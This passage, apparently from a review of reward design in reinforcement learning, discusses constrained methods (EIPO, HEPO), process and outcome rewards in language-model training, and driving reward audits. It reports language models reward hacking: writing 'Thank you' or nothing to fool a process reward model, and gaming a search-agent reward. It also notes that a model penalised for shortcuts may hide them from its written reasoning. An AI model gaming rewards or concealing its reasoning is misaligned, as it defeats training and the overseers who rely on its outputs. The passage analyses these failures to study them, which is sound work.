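Learning from another policy's actions also adds noise. If the task policy would take some action 90% of the time and the explorer takes it 1% of the time, the standard correction weights each example of it by a factor of 90. For two such actions in a row, the factor is 8,100. Practical methods therefore cap the factor or keep the two policies similar. However, an explorer kept close to the task policy cannot explore as widely.

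Chen and colleagues compared their own method with an adaptation of a 2021 method by Schäfer and others, which penalises the explorer for departing from the task policy. On the games where the RND bonus normally helps, the adaptation averaged 1.5 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1) and the plain bonus averaged 385 (86 to 757), on a scale set by the scores of agents without a bonus. This result covers one adaptation with one bonus, so it doesn't show that separate policies fail in general.

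### A floor set by the true reward alone

Chen and colleagues' own method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), starts from an ideal that gives the true reward complete priority:

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) = J*

where J* is the highest true return any policy can earn. The auxiliary reward can then only choose between policies that are equally good by the true reward. Nothing about the aid could violate Premise B.

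Nobody knows J* before solving the task, so EIPO replaces it with the return of a task-only policy, which trains at the same time as the main policy but only on the true reward. A Lagrange multiplier, α, enforces the constraint. The main policy trains on (1 + α) times the true reward plus the auxiliary reward. α rises when the main policy earns less true return than the task-only policy, which gives the true reward more weight, and falls when it earns more. The two policies take turns gathering experience, and both learn from all of it.

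In the navigation task, α fell for the first half million steps while the agent explored, levelled off as the agent found the rewarding spot, and rose after about a million steps. α also rose in most of the Atari games, much as it would under a fading schedule. In *Carnival*, however, it fell near the end of training, and the agent's score jumped.

Chen and colleagues compared methods across games by estimating the probability that a run of one method would beat a run of another, whatever the margin. Agents with a constant RND bonus had a 49% chance of beating agents with no bonus. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating agents with no bonus and a 59% chance of beating agents with the fading bonus. EIPO's improvement was less consistent when another exploration bonus replaced RND.

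EIPO's weak point is its substitute for J*. When the true reward is too sparse to learn from, the task-only policy earns almost none of it, so the constraint is very easy to satisfy. In the ten-step corridor, the coin-tossing robot succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, which would set the floor at about 0.001. Once the main policy does slightly better than that, α can fall to zero, leaving the plain sum of the true and intermediate rewards.

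Sharing experience between the two policies partly makes up for this. If the main policy reaches the dock by chance, the task-only policy can learn from that attempt, which raises the floor. EIPO can therefore protect a success once the agent has found one, but it can do little if the added reward keeps the agent from ever finding one.

### A floor set by the auxiliary reward

Lee and colleagues changed the reference policy. In many robot tasks, a policy trained only on a carefully engineered auxiliary reward earns more true return than one trained on the true reward. Their method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimization (HEPO), therefore uses that policy, π_H, to set the floor:

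maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

With a multiplier α of at least zero, the problem becomes

min over α, max over π, of J(π) + H(π) + α[J(π) − J(π_H)]

For a fixed α, the term αJ(π_H) is the same for every π, so the algorithm can drop it when it trains the main policy. The remaining terms are (1 + α)J(π) + H(π), which any standard algorithm can maximise by giving the agent (1 + α)r + h at each step, where r is the true reward and h the auxiliary one. The rule for α is

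α ← max(0, α − η[J(π) − J(π_H)])

where η is a step size, 0.01 in the experiments. Suppose the main policy succeeds in 40% of attempts and π_H in 60%. The difference is −0.2, so α rises by 0.002. After 500 updates with the same gap, α has gone from 0 to 1 and the true reward counts double. Once the main policy overtakes π_H, α starts to fall.

Each round of training goes as follows.

1. The main policy and π_H each make half of the attempts.
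2. The main policy trains on all of them, with the reward (1 + α)r + h.
3. π_H trains on all of them too, with the auxiliary reward h alone.
4. The algorithm estimates the gap in true return between the two policies from the same attempts and adjusts α.

In steps 2 and 3, the algorithm weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the policy that took it. Training two policies therefore takes no more attempts than training one. The implementation also smooths the estimated gap by taking the median of the last eight estimates, because α was otherwise unstable.

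In tests on three robot tasks, using the task-only policy as the floor, which is EIPO's approach, performed notably worse than using π_H. In a separate test, performance dropped midway through training when the policies took turns collecting experience instead of sharing each round. Lee and colleagues suspect that the experience from only one policy differed too much from what the other would do.

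### Twenty-nine robot tasks

The main comparison covered 29 simulated robot tasks, including walking, flying a small helicopter and handling objects with one or two robotic hands. In 24 of them, the true reward was 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 otherwise. In the other five, it measured progress or how closely the robot followed a commanded speed, so it was not sparse. The benchmark's creators had carefully engineered an auxiliary reward for every task. Lee and colleagues ran each method five times per task.

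A HEPO run had a 62% chance of earning more true return than a run trained on the auxiliary reward alone, and the lower end of the confidence interval was above 50%. None of the other methods improved on the auxiliary reward alone, but EIPO and the horizon-shortening method HuRL did better than training on the true reward alone. The plain sum did slightly worse than the auxiliary reward alone, though it used a weight of 1 for every task, and the researchers had chosen that weight using three of the tasks.

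Lee and colleagues found that potential-based shaping did no better than the true reward alone, and they take this as evidence that the invariance guarantee rarely holds in practice. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. They used the auxiliary reward itself as the potential, so the shaping reward was γh′ − h, where h and h′ are the auxiliary rewards at the current and next steps. A good potential estimates how much true return lies ahead, but these auxiliary rewards combine distances with terms such as penalties for large movements. These penalties also depend on actions, which the formula doesn't correct for. Lee and colleagues tested no other potentials, and poor learning wouldn't contradict the invariance theorem, which is about the best policy.

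The 62% figure is a modest advantage, but the auxiliary rewards were hard to beat. It doesn't measure how large the improvement was, since a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

### Twelve rewards by non-experts

Lee and colleagues then tested HEPO with less carefully designed rewards. They asked 12 graduate students, with varying experience of robotics and machine learning, to write an auxiliary reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. In a short time, each student trained a policy, watched videos of it, looked at the learning curves and revised the reward. One group worked with HEPO and the other with PPO, the standard algorithm on which HEPO builds, because having everyone tune their rewards to HEPO could have biased the comparison in its favor.

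The researchers then trained both methods on all 12 finished rewards. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is PPO with the benchmark's original reward, HEPO averaged 0.94 and PPO with the auxiliary reward alone averaged 0.44 over the middle half of the runs. HEPO was significantly better on 9 of the 12 rewards. HuRL and potential-based shaping, which again used the auxiliary reward as its potential, both scored 0.

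The students made ordinary mistakes. One reward gave large movements a weight of 1 instead of the original 7.5. Two rewards had the wrong sign on the distance to the cabinet, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from it.

HEPO's 0.94 is impressive for rewards like these, but it comes from a single task. HEPO also trained on both the true reward and the auxiliary one, while PPO trained only on the auxiliary reward. The reported comparison doesn't include PPO trained on the plain sum of the two, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the constraint and how much from training on the true reward at all. HEPO's performance still depended on the auxiliary reward. Across the 12 rewards, its score had a correlation of 0.9 with PPO's score on the same reward.

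### A floor is not a priority

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that HEPO reaches the best policy by the true reward. Even a perfect solution to HEPO's constrained problem can fall well short of J*. The constraint only requires a true return at least as high as that of π_H, so π_H itself always meets it. Above that minimum, HEPO can still trade true return for auxiliary return.

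Suppose a task allows four policies.

| Policy | True return J | Auxiliary return H | J + H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward alone | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Trained on the auxiliary reward alone (π_H) | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 9.95 | 10.65 |
| Best by the true reward | 1 | 9 | 10 |

HEPO's floor is 0.6. The compromise meets it and has the highest sum, so HEPO selects the compromise, even though its true return is 0.3 lower than the best policy's. HEPO would select the best policy only if α stayed above about 2.2, but α falls whenever the main policy beats π_H. EIPO's ideal constraint would select the best policy, but its practical version, with a floor of 0.02 from the task-only policy, would also select the compromise.

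In fact, with perfect training, HEPO's constraint makes no difference at all. Let π be any policy that maximises the plain sum. It scores at least as high on the sum as π_H does, so

J(π) − J(π_H) ≥ H(π_H) − H(π)

The right side cannot be negative, because π_H has the highest auxiliary return of any policy. So π earns at least as much true return as π_H even without the constraint. HEPO and plain addition therefore have the same solutions, so the distortion bound for plain addition also applies to HEPO.

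The robot one step from its dock shows how little HEPO's constraint can guarantee. If the robot earns a point for each step towards the dock, the policy with the highest auxiliary return shuttles back and forth forever and never docks. That policy's true return is 0, so HEPO requires a true return of only 0 or more. Shuttling meets this requirement and earns 4.7 in true and auxiliary return combined, against 2 for docking, so HEPO's solution is to shuttle.

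The constraint can still help in real training, where the main policy often falls behind π_H. When it does, α rises and pushes the main policy back towards the true reward, and the main policy can learn from π_H's attempts in the meantime. This helps with Premise C and may explain why HEPO beat plain addition on the robot tasks, but it does no more for Premise B than plain addition does.

HEPO's floor is low when the auxiliary reward is bad, as it may be when a sign error rewards a robot arm for moving away from the cabinet, whereas EIPO's is low when the true reward is too sparse to learn from. Neither method gives much protection on a task with both faults. Designers most need an auxiliary reward on such tasks, but they are also least able to check it there.

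Designers who know what success rate is achievable can set the floor themselves. If they know that some policy succeeds 95% of the time, they can require that rate, and the auxiliary reward can then lower the success rate by at most five percentage points. Training may still fail to find a policy that meets the requirement, but the designers will see that it failed. HEPO and EIPO are for tasks where no achievable rate is known, but they require keeping two policies in memory at once, which Lee and colleagues expect to hinder HEPO's use with large language models.

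## Outcome and process rewards in language-model training

Developers who train large language models to reason usually use a single policy and keep outcome and process rewards separate in the formula that scores its responses.

The sparse true reward is an outcome reward. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a verifier (a program or another model) checks the answer and typically gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The main auxiliary reward is a process reward, which a learned model or an AI judge gives by scoring the steps of the reasoning.

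Developers train process reward models on solutions with a label for each step. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that a label may record whether the step itself is correct, or it may estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from that step onwards. The second kind of label is a value, like those of the corridor robot's positions, so adding up such scores as if they were rewards conflates values with rewards.

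Liu and colleagues report that process scores are often better than outcome scores for choosing among finished solutions. In training, however, outcome rewards can do better, and process rewards may lead to severe reward hacking. One likely reason is that a model in training keeps adapting to produce whatever the scorer scores highly, while finished solutions are already fixed.

### When every response fails, the weight on a bonus disappears

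Most of the experiments described below use GRPO or a close variant, often with a group of eight responses to each prompt. In the usual version, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If one response in a group of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

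This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 41.7% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 79.2% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass through the training data, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

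An auxiliary reward seems most useful on exactly these prompts, and a cautious designer would give it a small weight so that it can't compete with correctness. Suppose each response also earns λh, where h is 1 if the response uses headings and 0 if it doesn't. When every response is wrong, λh is the whole reward. If h has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s within the group, the advantage is

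(λh − λm) / λs = (h − m) / s

and the weight λ has cancelled. If one of four wrong responses has headings, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the bonus is worth 0.5 or 0.001. The model would have received the same advantages if that response had been the only correct one.

When a group contains both correct and wrong responses, a small bonus for headings has little effect. Suppose one response is correct without headings, one is wrong with headings, and two are wrong without headings. A bonus of 0.01 then gives advantages of 1.73, −0.56, −0.59 and −0.59. If every response in the group is wrong, the bonus alone determines the advantages.

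The distortion bound does not prevent this, because it limits the loss only for a policy that scores at least as high on the sum of the rewards as the best policy under the true reward does. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, so it no longer optimizes that sum. A tiny bonus can therefore barely affect Premise B (non-interference) and still seriously undermine Premise C (attainment).

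The harm depends on the bonus. Rewarding headings may be harmless, and once every response has them, the rewards in the group are equal again and the bonus stops changing the model. A bonus for short responses could teach the model to give up on hard problems, making it even less likely to produce the correct answer that would let the verifier's reward affect training again. Scores from an AI judge add a further problem because the judge will rarely give four responses identical marks, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even trivial differences into full-sized updates.

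Some versions of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation. With λ at 0.01, the advantages in the all-wrong group are then 0.0075 and −0.0025, so λ again affects the size of the update, although the bonus is still the only thing the model learns from that prompt. Another precaution is to skip groups whose rewards barely differ, as *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) does when the standard deviation is below 0.0001. But its formula also adds 0.10 for correct formatting, whether or not the answer is right. If seven of eight wrong responses are correctly formatted, the standard deviation is 0.033, so the group is not skipped. The malformed response gets an advantage of −2.65, and the seven correctly formatted wrong answers become slightly more likely. This particular bonus is probably harmless, since the verifier needs a readable answer anyway.

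### Models that learned to think without solving

Process rewards can also go wrong because of how the algorithm combines them. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Stop Summation* with a method they call PURE. They trained a process reward model on mathematical solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, then used it to train three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

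Reinforcement learning normally credits each step of a response with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. With this method, training collapsed at about training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. In one response from the training run, the first three steps thought about the problem and the next six tried to solve it. The thinking steps scored well, probably because they contained little that could be wrong, while several of the solution steps had errors and scored badly. The update made thinking more likely and solving less likely, and the model learned to think about problems without trying to solve them.

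One of the runs that collapsed also had a verifier that accurately rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems, but the run collapsed just as early.

PURE replaces the sum with the lowest score in the response. One bad step can invalidate a whole solution, and researchers already use the lowest score to rank finished solutions. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7. Each of the first three steps gets a return of −0.6, because the mistake occurs at or after that step, and the fourth gets 0. Extra steps cannot raise the minimum, so the model gains nothing from padding.

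Taking the minimum prevented the early collapse but only delayed reward hacking. When the model trained on process rewards alone, its process reward was rising by step 270 while its share of correct answers dropped sharply. It had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without taking into account that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used PURE with process rewards alone.

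The choice of baseline could also cause reward hacking. One version of the algorithm subtracted the other responses' average process reward at every step, so a solution with more steps lost more reward than a shorter one with the same minimum process reward. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

The best model was trained with process rewards on every problem and correct-answer rewards on a random 10% of them. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already specialised in mathematics.

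| Reward used in training | Average of five tests | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Process rewards only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Correct answers only, on all problems | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Process rewards, plus correct answers on 10% | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

The paper gives 49.3 as the average for process rewards only, but the five scores average 48.3. Nearly all of the combination's lead came from one test, AMC23. Its lead on the other two base models was smaller, at 2.0 and 2.7 points, but did not depend on one test. The runs with process rewards matched the accuracy of the run with correct answers alone in about 30% as many training steps.

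These scores come from the best version of each model saved during training. This makes process rewards used alone look better than they would in practice, because without correct answers, no one could tell which version was best or when the reward hacking had begun. Even a few hundred problems with known answers would help identify both.

Correct-answer rewards did not always prevent training from collapsing, however. In a run with doubled process rewards, training went well until step 360. At step 361, the verifier began accepting some long, highly repetitive responses because their final answers were right, and by step 365 accuracy had collapsed. The verifier checked only the final answer, and the process reward model had not been trained on similar responses. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses no reward, but the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.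 Hackable verifiers are a problem for any method that relies on correct answers, including the gates described next.

### Paying for good steps only when the answer is right

With a correctness gate, the model earns the process reward only when its final answer is correct, so it cannot make up for a wrong answer with steps that score well.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, use a hard gate on problems that end with a claim to prove. A model can imitate a proof by copying the claim into its last line and filling the middle with invalid steps, and a judge that looks at the reasoning may be impressed. Their AI judge scores the reasoning from 1 to 5. If p is that score, a correct response earns

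0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

and a wrong one earns 0. They compared this rule with a soft gate, which allowed some reward for wrong answers, and with a plain weighted sum that had no gate. Accuracy was 45.65% with the hard gate, 41.30% with the soft gate and 39.13% without one. In the run without a gate, 34% of the wrong responses had a process score of 3 or more.

The results are in the expected order, but the dataset has only 151 problems, and the researchers used 105 of them for training. The three accuracies match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers on the remaining 46, so the hard gate apparently beat no gate by three problems. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The AI judge also decides whether a proof is correct, by comparing it with a human-written solution, so a false proof that the judge accepts can open the gate and receive the reward behind it.

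*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what can happen without a gate. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The main reward was F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma added a reward for answers that drew on the retrieved passages and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for malformed tool calls.

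Around step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its exact-match score had fallen to 19.9%. Most of the monitored metrics still looked good, because the agent made few unnecessary searches and its answers looked well supported. Around step 1302, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. After Verma doubled the limit, training collapsed again at step 1416.

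He concluded that the structure of the reward caused the problem and that changing the weights would only move it elsewhere. That is too strong for a policy that maximises a plain sum of rewards, because small enough weights limit the loss. It is more accurate when an algorithm normalises rewards within each group, because a small weight then gives no protection on prompts the agent always fails.

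Verma's new formula was F1 + gB, where B is the total of the other rewards and penalties. The gate g equals F1 multiplied by a smooth function of F1, so it is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. An almost-correct answer still gets some credit for good searching. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. However, the gate also removes the penalties when F1 is 0, so the agent can search fifty times and answer wrongly with no extra penalty.

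Verma acknowledges that the evidence is incomplete. A run without the gate finished without collapsing but performed worse, so collapse isn't inevitable without a gate. Of the changes he tested to the reward's structure, a gate with a fixed weight performed worst. He stopped a run that used only the F1 reward at around step 600, after it had collapsed and the agent had begun to spam the search tool, which suggests that the agent needed the other terms. The tests that removed one term at a time are mostly unfinished. The run without the reward for using retrieved passages ran out of memory at about step 618, he paused the one without the search-count penalty at about step 250, and the one without the repetition penalty had not started.

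### How much correctness a gate can cost

A short argument shows what a gate guarantees. Suppose a correct answer earns between α and 1, depending on the process score, and a wrong answer earns 0. Let J be a policy's success rate and R its average reward. Since only correct answers earn anything,

αJ ≤ R ≤ J

for every policy. Let π be the policy with the highest average reward and π* the one with the highest success rate. Then

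J(π) ≥ R(π) ≥ R(π*) ≥ αJ(π*)

so the best policy under the gated reward keeps at least α times the best achievable success rate. If α is 0.6 and some policy could succeed 90% of the time, the one that training aims for succeeds at least 54% of the time.

This guarantee matters most on hard tasks. Suppose no policy can succeed more than 5% of the time. With an ungated bonus of up to 0.4 for good style, a policy that is always stylish but never correct gets an average reward of 0.4, while one that is correct 5% of the time but has no style gets 0.05. With the gate, the first policy gets nothing and the second gets at least 0.03.

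But a gated reward can still favor a less accurate policy with a better style. A policy that is correct 90% of the time, in a style that earns 0.6 per correct answer, averages 0.54. A policy that is correct 60% of the time, in a style that earns 1, averages 0.60, so training should prefer it even though it succeeds 30 percentage points less often. Premise B fails even though no wrong answer earns a reward. The formula used by Tu and colleagues is slightly safer because the judge's lowest score is 1, so a correct answer earns at least 0.7 rather than 0.6. With that minimum, the policy that is correct 90% of the time would average at least 0.63 and be preferred.

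Raising α helps less in GRPO than the bound suggests. When every response in a group is correct, the outcome reward cancels as before, and the process score alone determines the update. If three of four correct answers score 0.99 and the fourth scores 1, the first three get advantages of −0.58 and the fourth gets 1.73. The model then becomes less likely to repeat the first three solutions, although they are correct, because the judge scored them slightly lower.

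*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about large images by zooming in on one part after another. The researchers recorded people's mouse movements as they searched 1,104 images. An AI judge compares each of the model's searches with the human search of the same image and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The reward is that score if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Because the reward for a correct answer has no floor above 0, α is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing.

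Even so, the method beat training on correct answers alone in all 24 combinations of four models and six benchmarks. Average accuracy was 44.3% versus 34.0% for one model and 47.8% versus 41.5% for another. On the hardest benchmark, training on correct answers alone raised accuracy by a relative 28.6%, but the judged quality of the searches behind correct answers fell by 8.4%. When only the answer counts, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search, so training reinforces lucky guesses too. The bound describes the worst case, in which the process score conflicts with correctness. Here, looking in the right place helps the model answer correctly, so the two rewards mostly agree.

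The process reward also helped after its removal. A further stage of training on correct answers alone added 6.13 points if the first stage had used the process reward and 0.91 if it had not. That sequence ends with training on the true reward alone, as it does when designers fade out an auxiliary reward.

A gated bonus, given only when the answer is correct, can also change how a model works without helping much. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a model with a zoom tool on questions about the spatial layout of a scene. With a reward for correct answers alone, accuracy rose to 59.2% while tool use fell to about 2% of attempts. They then tried two bonuses for using the tool, one of them gated. With these bonuses, the model used the tool constantly, but accuracy improved only marginally. The best results came from a term that encouraged varied responses, even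 though tool use still declined. Both bonuses were based on the assumption that more zooming meant better reasoning, and gating a bonus does not correct that kind of assumption.

### Help when no answer is right

A hard gate avoids the all-wrong trap because every wrong response earns exactly 0. But the model then learns nothing from prompts where all its responses are wrong, which is the problem process rewards were meant to solve. Verma warns that if F1 is close to zero on almost every attempt, his gate stays closed on almost all of them. He recommends first training the model on worked examples, adding partial credit or starting with easier problems. Tu and colleagues instead use hints. During training, they put solutions to the easier sub-questions in the prompt, so the model is more likely to reach a correct proof and open the gate. They remove the hints for testing.

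VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, does the opposite of a correctness gate. The model learns from the verifier alone when a group contains both right and wrong answers, from the process reward model alone when every answer is wrong, and not at all when every answer is right.

| Method | All responses wrong | Some right, some wrong | All responses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| H²R and HaPRL | No update | Correctness and process score | Process score |
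| VeriGate | Process score | Correctness | No update |

VeriGate therefore relies less on process rewards as the language model improves. With eight responses per prompt, it would use the process reward model 66% of the time on a problem that the language model solves in 5% of attempts, 6% of the time at a 30% success rate, and 0.4% of the time at 50%. Like a fading schedule, VeriGate phases out the extra reward, but it does so separately for each prompt, according to the language model's actual success. On a prompt that the language model never solves, however, VeriGate keeps using the process reward model indefinitely.

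Within an all-wrong group, VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick that shifts or rescales all of these sums in the same way doesn't change the advantages. They present this as protection against reward hacking, and it does rule out gains from a trick that every response shares. But the proof relies on the same cancellation that made λ irrelevant, so a trick that appears in one response out of eight still gives that response a full-sized advantage.

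The next table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| One process score per response, no gate | 10.0 |
| One process score per response, with VeriGate's gate | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step-by-step scores, no gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate made the largest difference, raising the score with the cruder process reward from 10.0% to 26.7%, within about a point of the full method. The paper reports average improvements over GRPO of about 20% and 12% for its two model sizes, but these are relative gains averaged over the tests. In percentage points, the average gains are about 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one. One test, AMC, accounts for about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain.

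VeriGate also appeared to hack its process reward less than a model trained on one process score per response. That model's responses scored an average of 0.51 on the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 on a different one, while VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14. On these prompts, fewer than 2% of either model's answers were correct, so the better process score had not led to more correct answers.

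A model's past attempts can also supply intermediate rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) describes a method that compares how often each action in each state has occurred in successful and failed attempts. If an action appears at a given step in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, it gets a bonus proportional to log(30/10), or about 1.1. An action more common in failures gets a negative bonus. The method caps the bonus in both directions and adds it to the reward of 1 for success.

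They prove that in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the success rate, whatever the weight and the cap. This holds because every failed attempt earns less than some successful alternative. If a failed attempt shares steps with past successes, every step after the last shared one earns the lowest possible bonus. The agent could instead have copied a past success from that shared step, which would have earned at least as much bonus and an extra 1 for succeeding. If the failed attempt shares no step with a past success, it earns the lowest bonus throughout, so any successful route would earn more.

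The argument can fail when outcomes depend partly on chance, because an action that succeeded once by luck may look promising but fail when repeated. The proof also assumes exact counts, while the practical version trains a classifier to tell successful from unsuccessful behaviour. In experiments with simulated and real robot arms, the method still learned faster than training on success alone. It passed 80% success on three real tasks, including opening a drawer, and on two of these the robot failed to improve without it. With the method, one large robot-control model needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success on four simulated tasks.

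Tsao and colleagues leave language models to future work. Writing text is deterministic in their sense, since adding a word to a response always produces the same longer response. But two solutions to a hard problem rarely share more than their opening words, so counts would provide little information about later steps. A classifier would have to generalise from one solution to another, which would make it a learned process reward model with the usual weaknesses. The method also needs some successes to learn from, so it cannot help a model find its first solution to a problem.

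### A penalty on written reasoning

These process rewards all depend on what the model writes, and a model can change what it writes without changing how it reaches its answer. If developers penalise a model for shortcuts they find in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. Not mentioning them may be easier to learn, since the model can keep reaching its answers as before. The developers would see fewer shortcuts in either case.

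A correctness gate would not prevent this if the verifier accepted the answers that the shortcuts produced. A judge reading the reasoning would also find less to object to than before.

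## How reward designers combine the two in practice

Premise A (accuracy) also requires designers to write down the true reward separately from the rewards added to help learning. Designers seldom did this in published research on self-driving cars.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They reconstructed the complete reward function for ten of the papers, which usually required writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions. The ten papers date from 2017 to 2020 and the audit appeared in a journal in 2023, so its counts describe past practice.

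Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. Some of their rewards penalised a car for changing lanes, and one penalised it for having the turn signal on. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, and eight of those clearly used shaping. None of the eight explicitly separated its shaping from the true reward, used a recognised safe method, or discussed whether its shaping was safe. Only two acknowledged that they used shaping. One of these, about a racing game, attributed its car's poor racing lines partly to the reward, which kept the car in the centre of the track.

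Only three of the eight papers reported the return their cars earned, and most compared cars on other measures. If a car crashes often and nobody reports its return, readers can't tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or maximised a reward that penalises crashes too little.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues checked whether reward functions were too tolerant of crashes by comparing two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Almost everyone would choose the second, so an accurate reward must give it the higher return.

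The paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator, used a reward of 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of speed gained. It deducted 2 points for moving fully into the opposite lane and 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a 1 km route, a car that swerves out of its lane and crashes halfway at 60 km/h earns

500 + (0.05 × 60) − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

The parked car earns 0. Under this reward, a wreck costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

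| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | Shaping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA routes | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | Yes |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | Yes |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | No |
| Driving through a crowd | −515.7 | −120 | −31.4 | No |

Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of them ranked the crash above staying parked. All seven included shaping, while the two that ranked staying parked higher did not. This doesn't prove shaping caused the errors. In CARLA, the 500 points come from progress towards the destination, which Knox and colleagues count as a legitimate aim of driving.

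Separating the intermediate rewards from the true reward would still have helped. Every term in the CARLA reward is a change in some quantity, such as distance or speed, so without discounting the whole reward is a difference in potential. The designers could have added it to a separate true reward for arriving and not crashing. If they had also set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, as Grześ requires, the car would have lost its 500 points on impact.

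A car trained on a reward that ranks a crash above staying parked won't necessarily learn to crash, since arriving safely scores about twice as much. The error matters when the car drives so badly that it should stay parked. Even the two rewards that passed the first test were far too lenient on such a car. At the junction, a crash scores 9.1 points less than staying parked and a safe crossing scores 1.8 more, so about five safe crossings make up for one crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores higher than parking even for a car that crashes about every 110 metres.

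Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest, for driving through a crowd, allowed crashes 2,000 times as often as such a driver has them. The CARLA reward would have to deduct about 2 million points per crash to hold a car to the drunk teenager's level of safety.

These figures depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues had to guess some route lengths and left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used. One of the seven failures was the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But most of the margins are wide enough that different guesses probably wouldn't reverse the ranking.

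Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because a car that loses 2 million points per crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest putting the full penalty in the true reward and offsetting part of it with a temporary shaping reward that shrinks as the car improves. If designers use only one reward function, the lower penalty becomes a permanent part of the task.

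*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design in driving research. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea behind the crash test to a general metric of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. According to the paper, the metric may mislead designers if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what that person believes.

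### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Eight of the driving papers' research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error, training an agent and adjusting the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. Reward designers outside driving also work this way. Knox's slides describe a survey of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners in which 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

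A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm the designer used. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this in the grid world of hunger and thirst from Singh, Lewis and Barto, where the true measure is time spent not hungry. They ranked reward functions by the true score that agents achieved with them, then changed the learning algorithm or its settings and ranked them again. The best reward differed between set-ups in every experiment. The rankings had a correlation (Kendall's tau) below 0.2, which means that, given two rewards, two set-ups agreed on the better one at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

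Booth and colleagues then watched experts design rewards for the same task, and 68% of them overfitted. One participant first tried a reward that averaged 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN, but eventually chose one that averaged 1,031 with the same algorithm.

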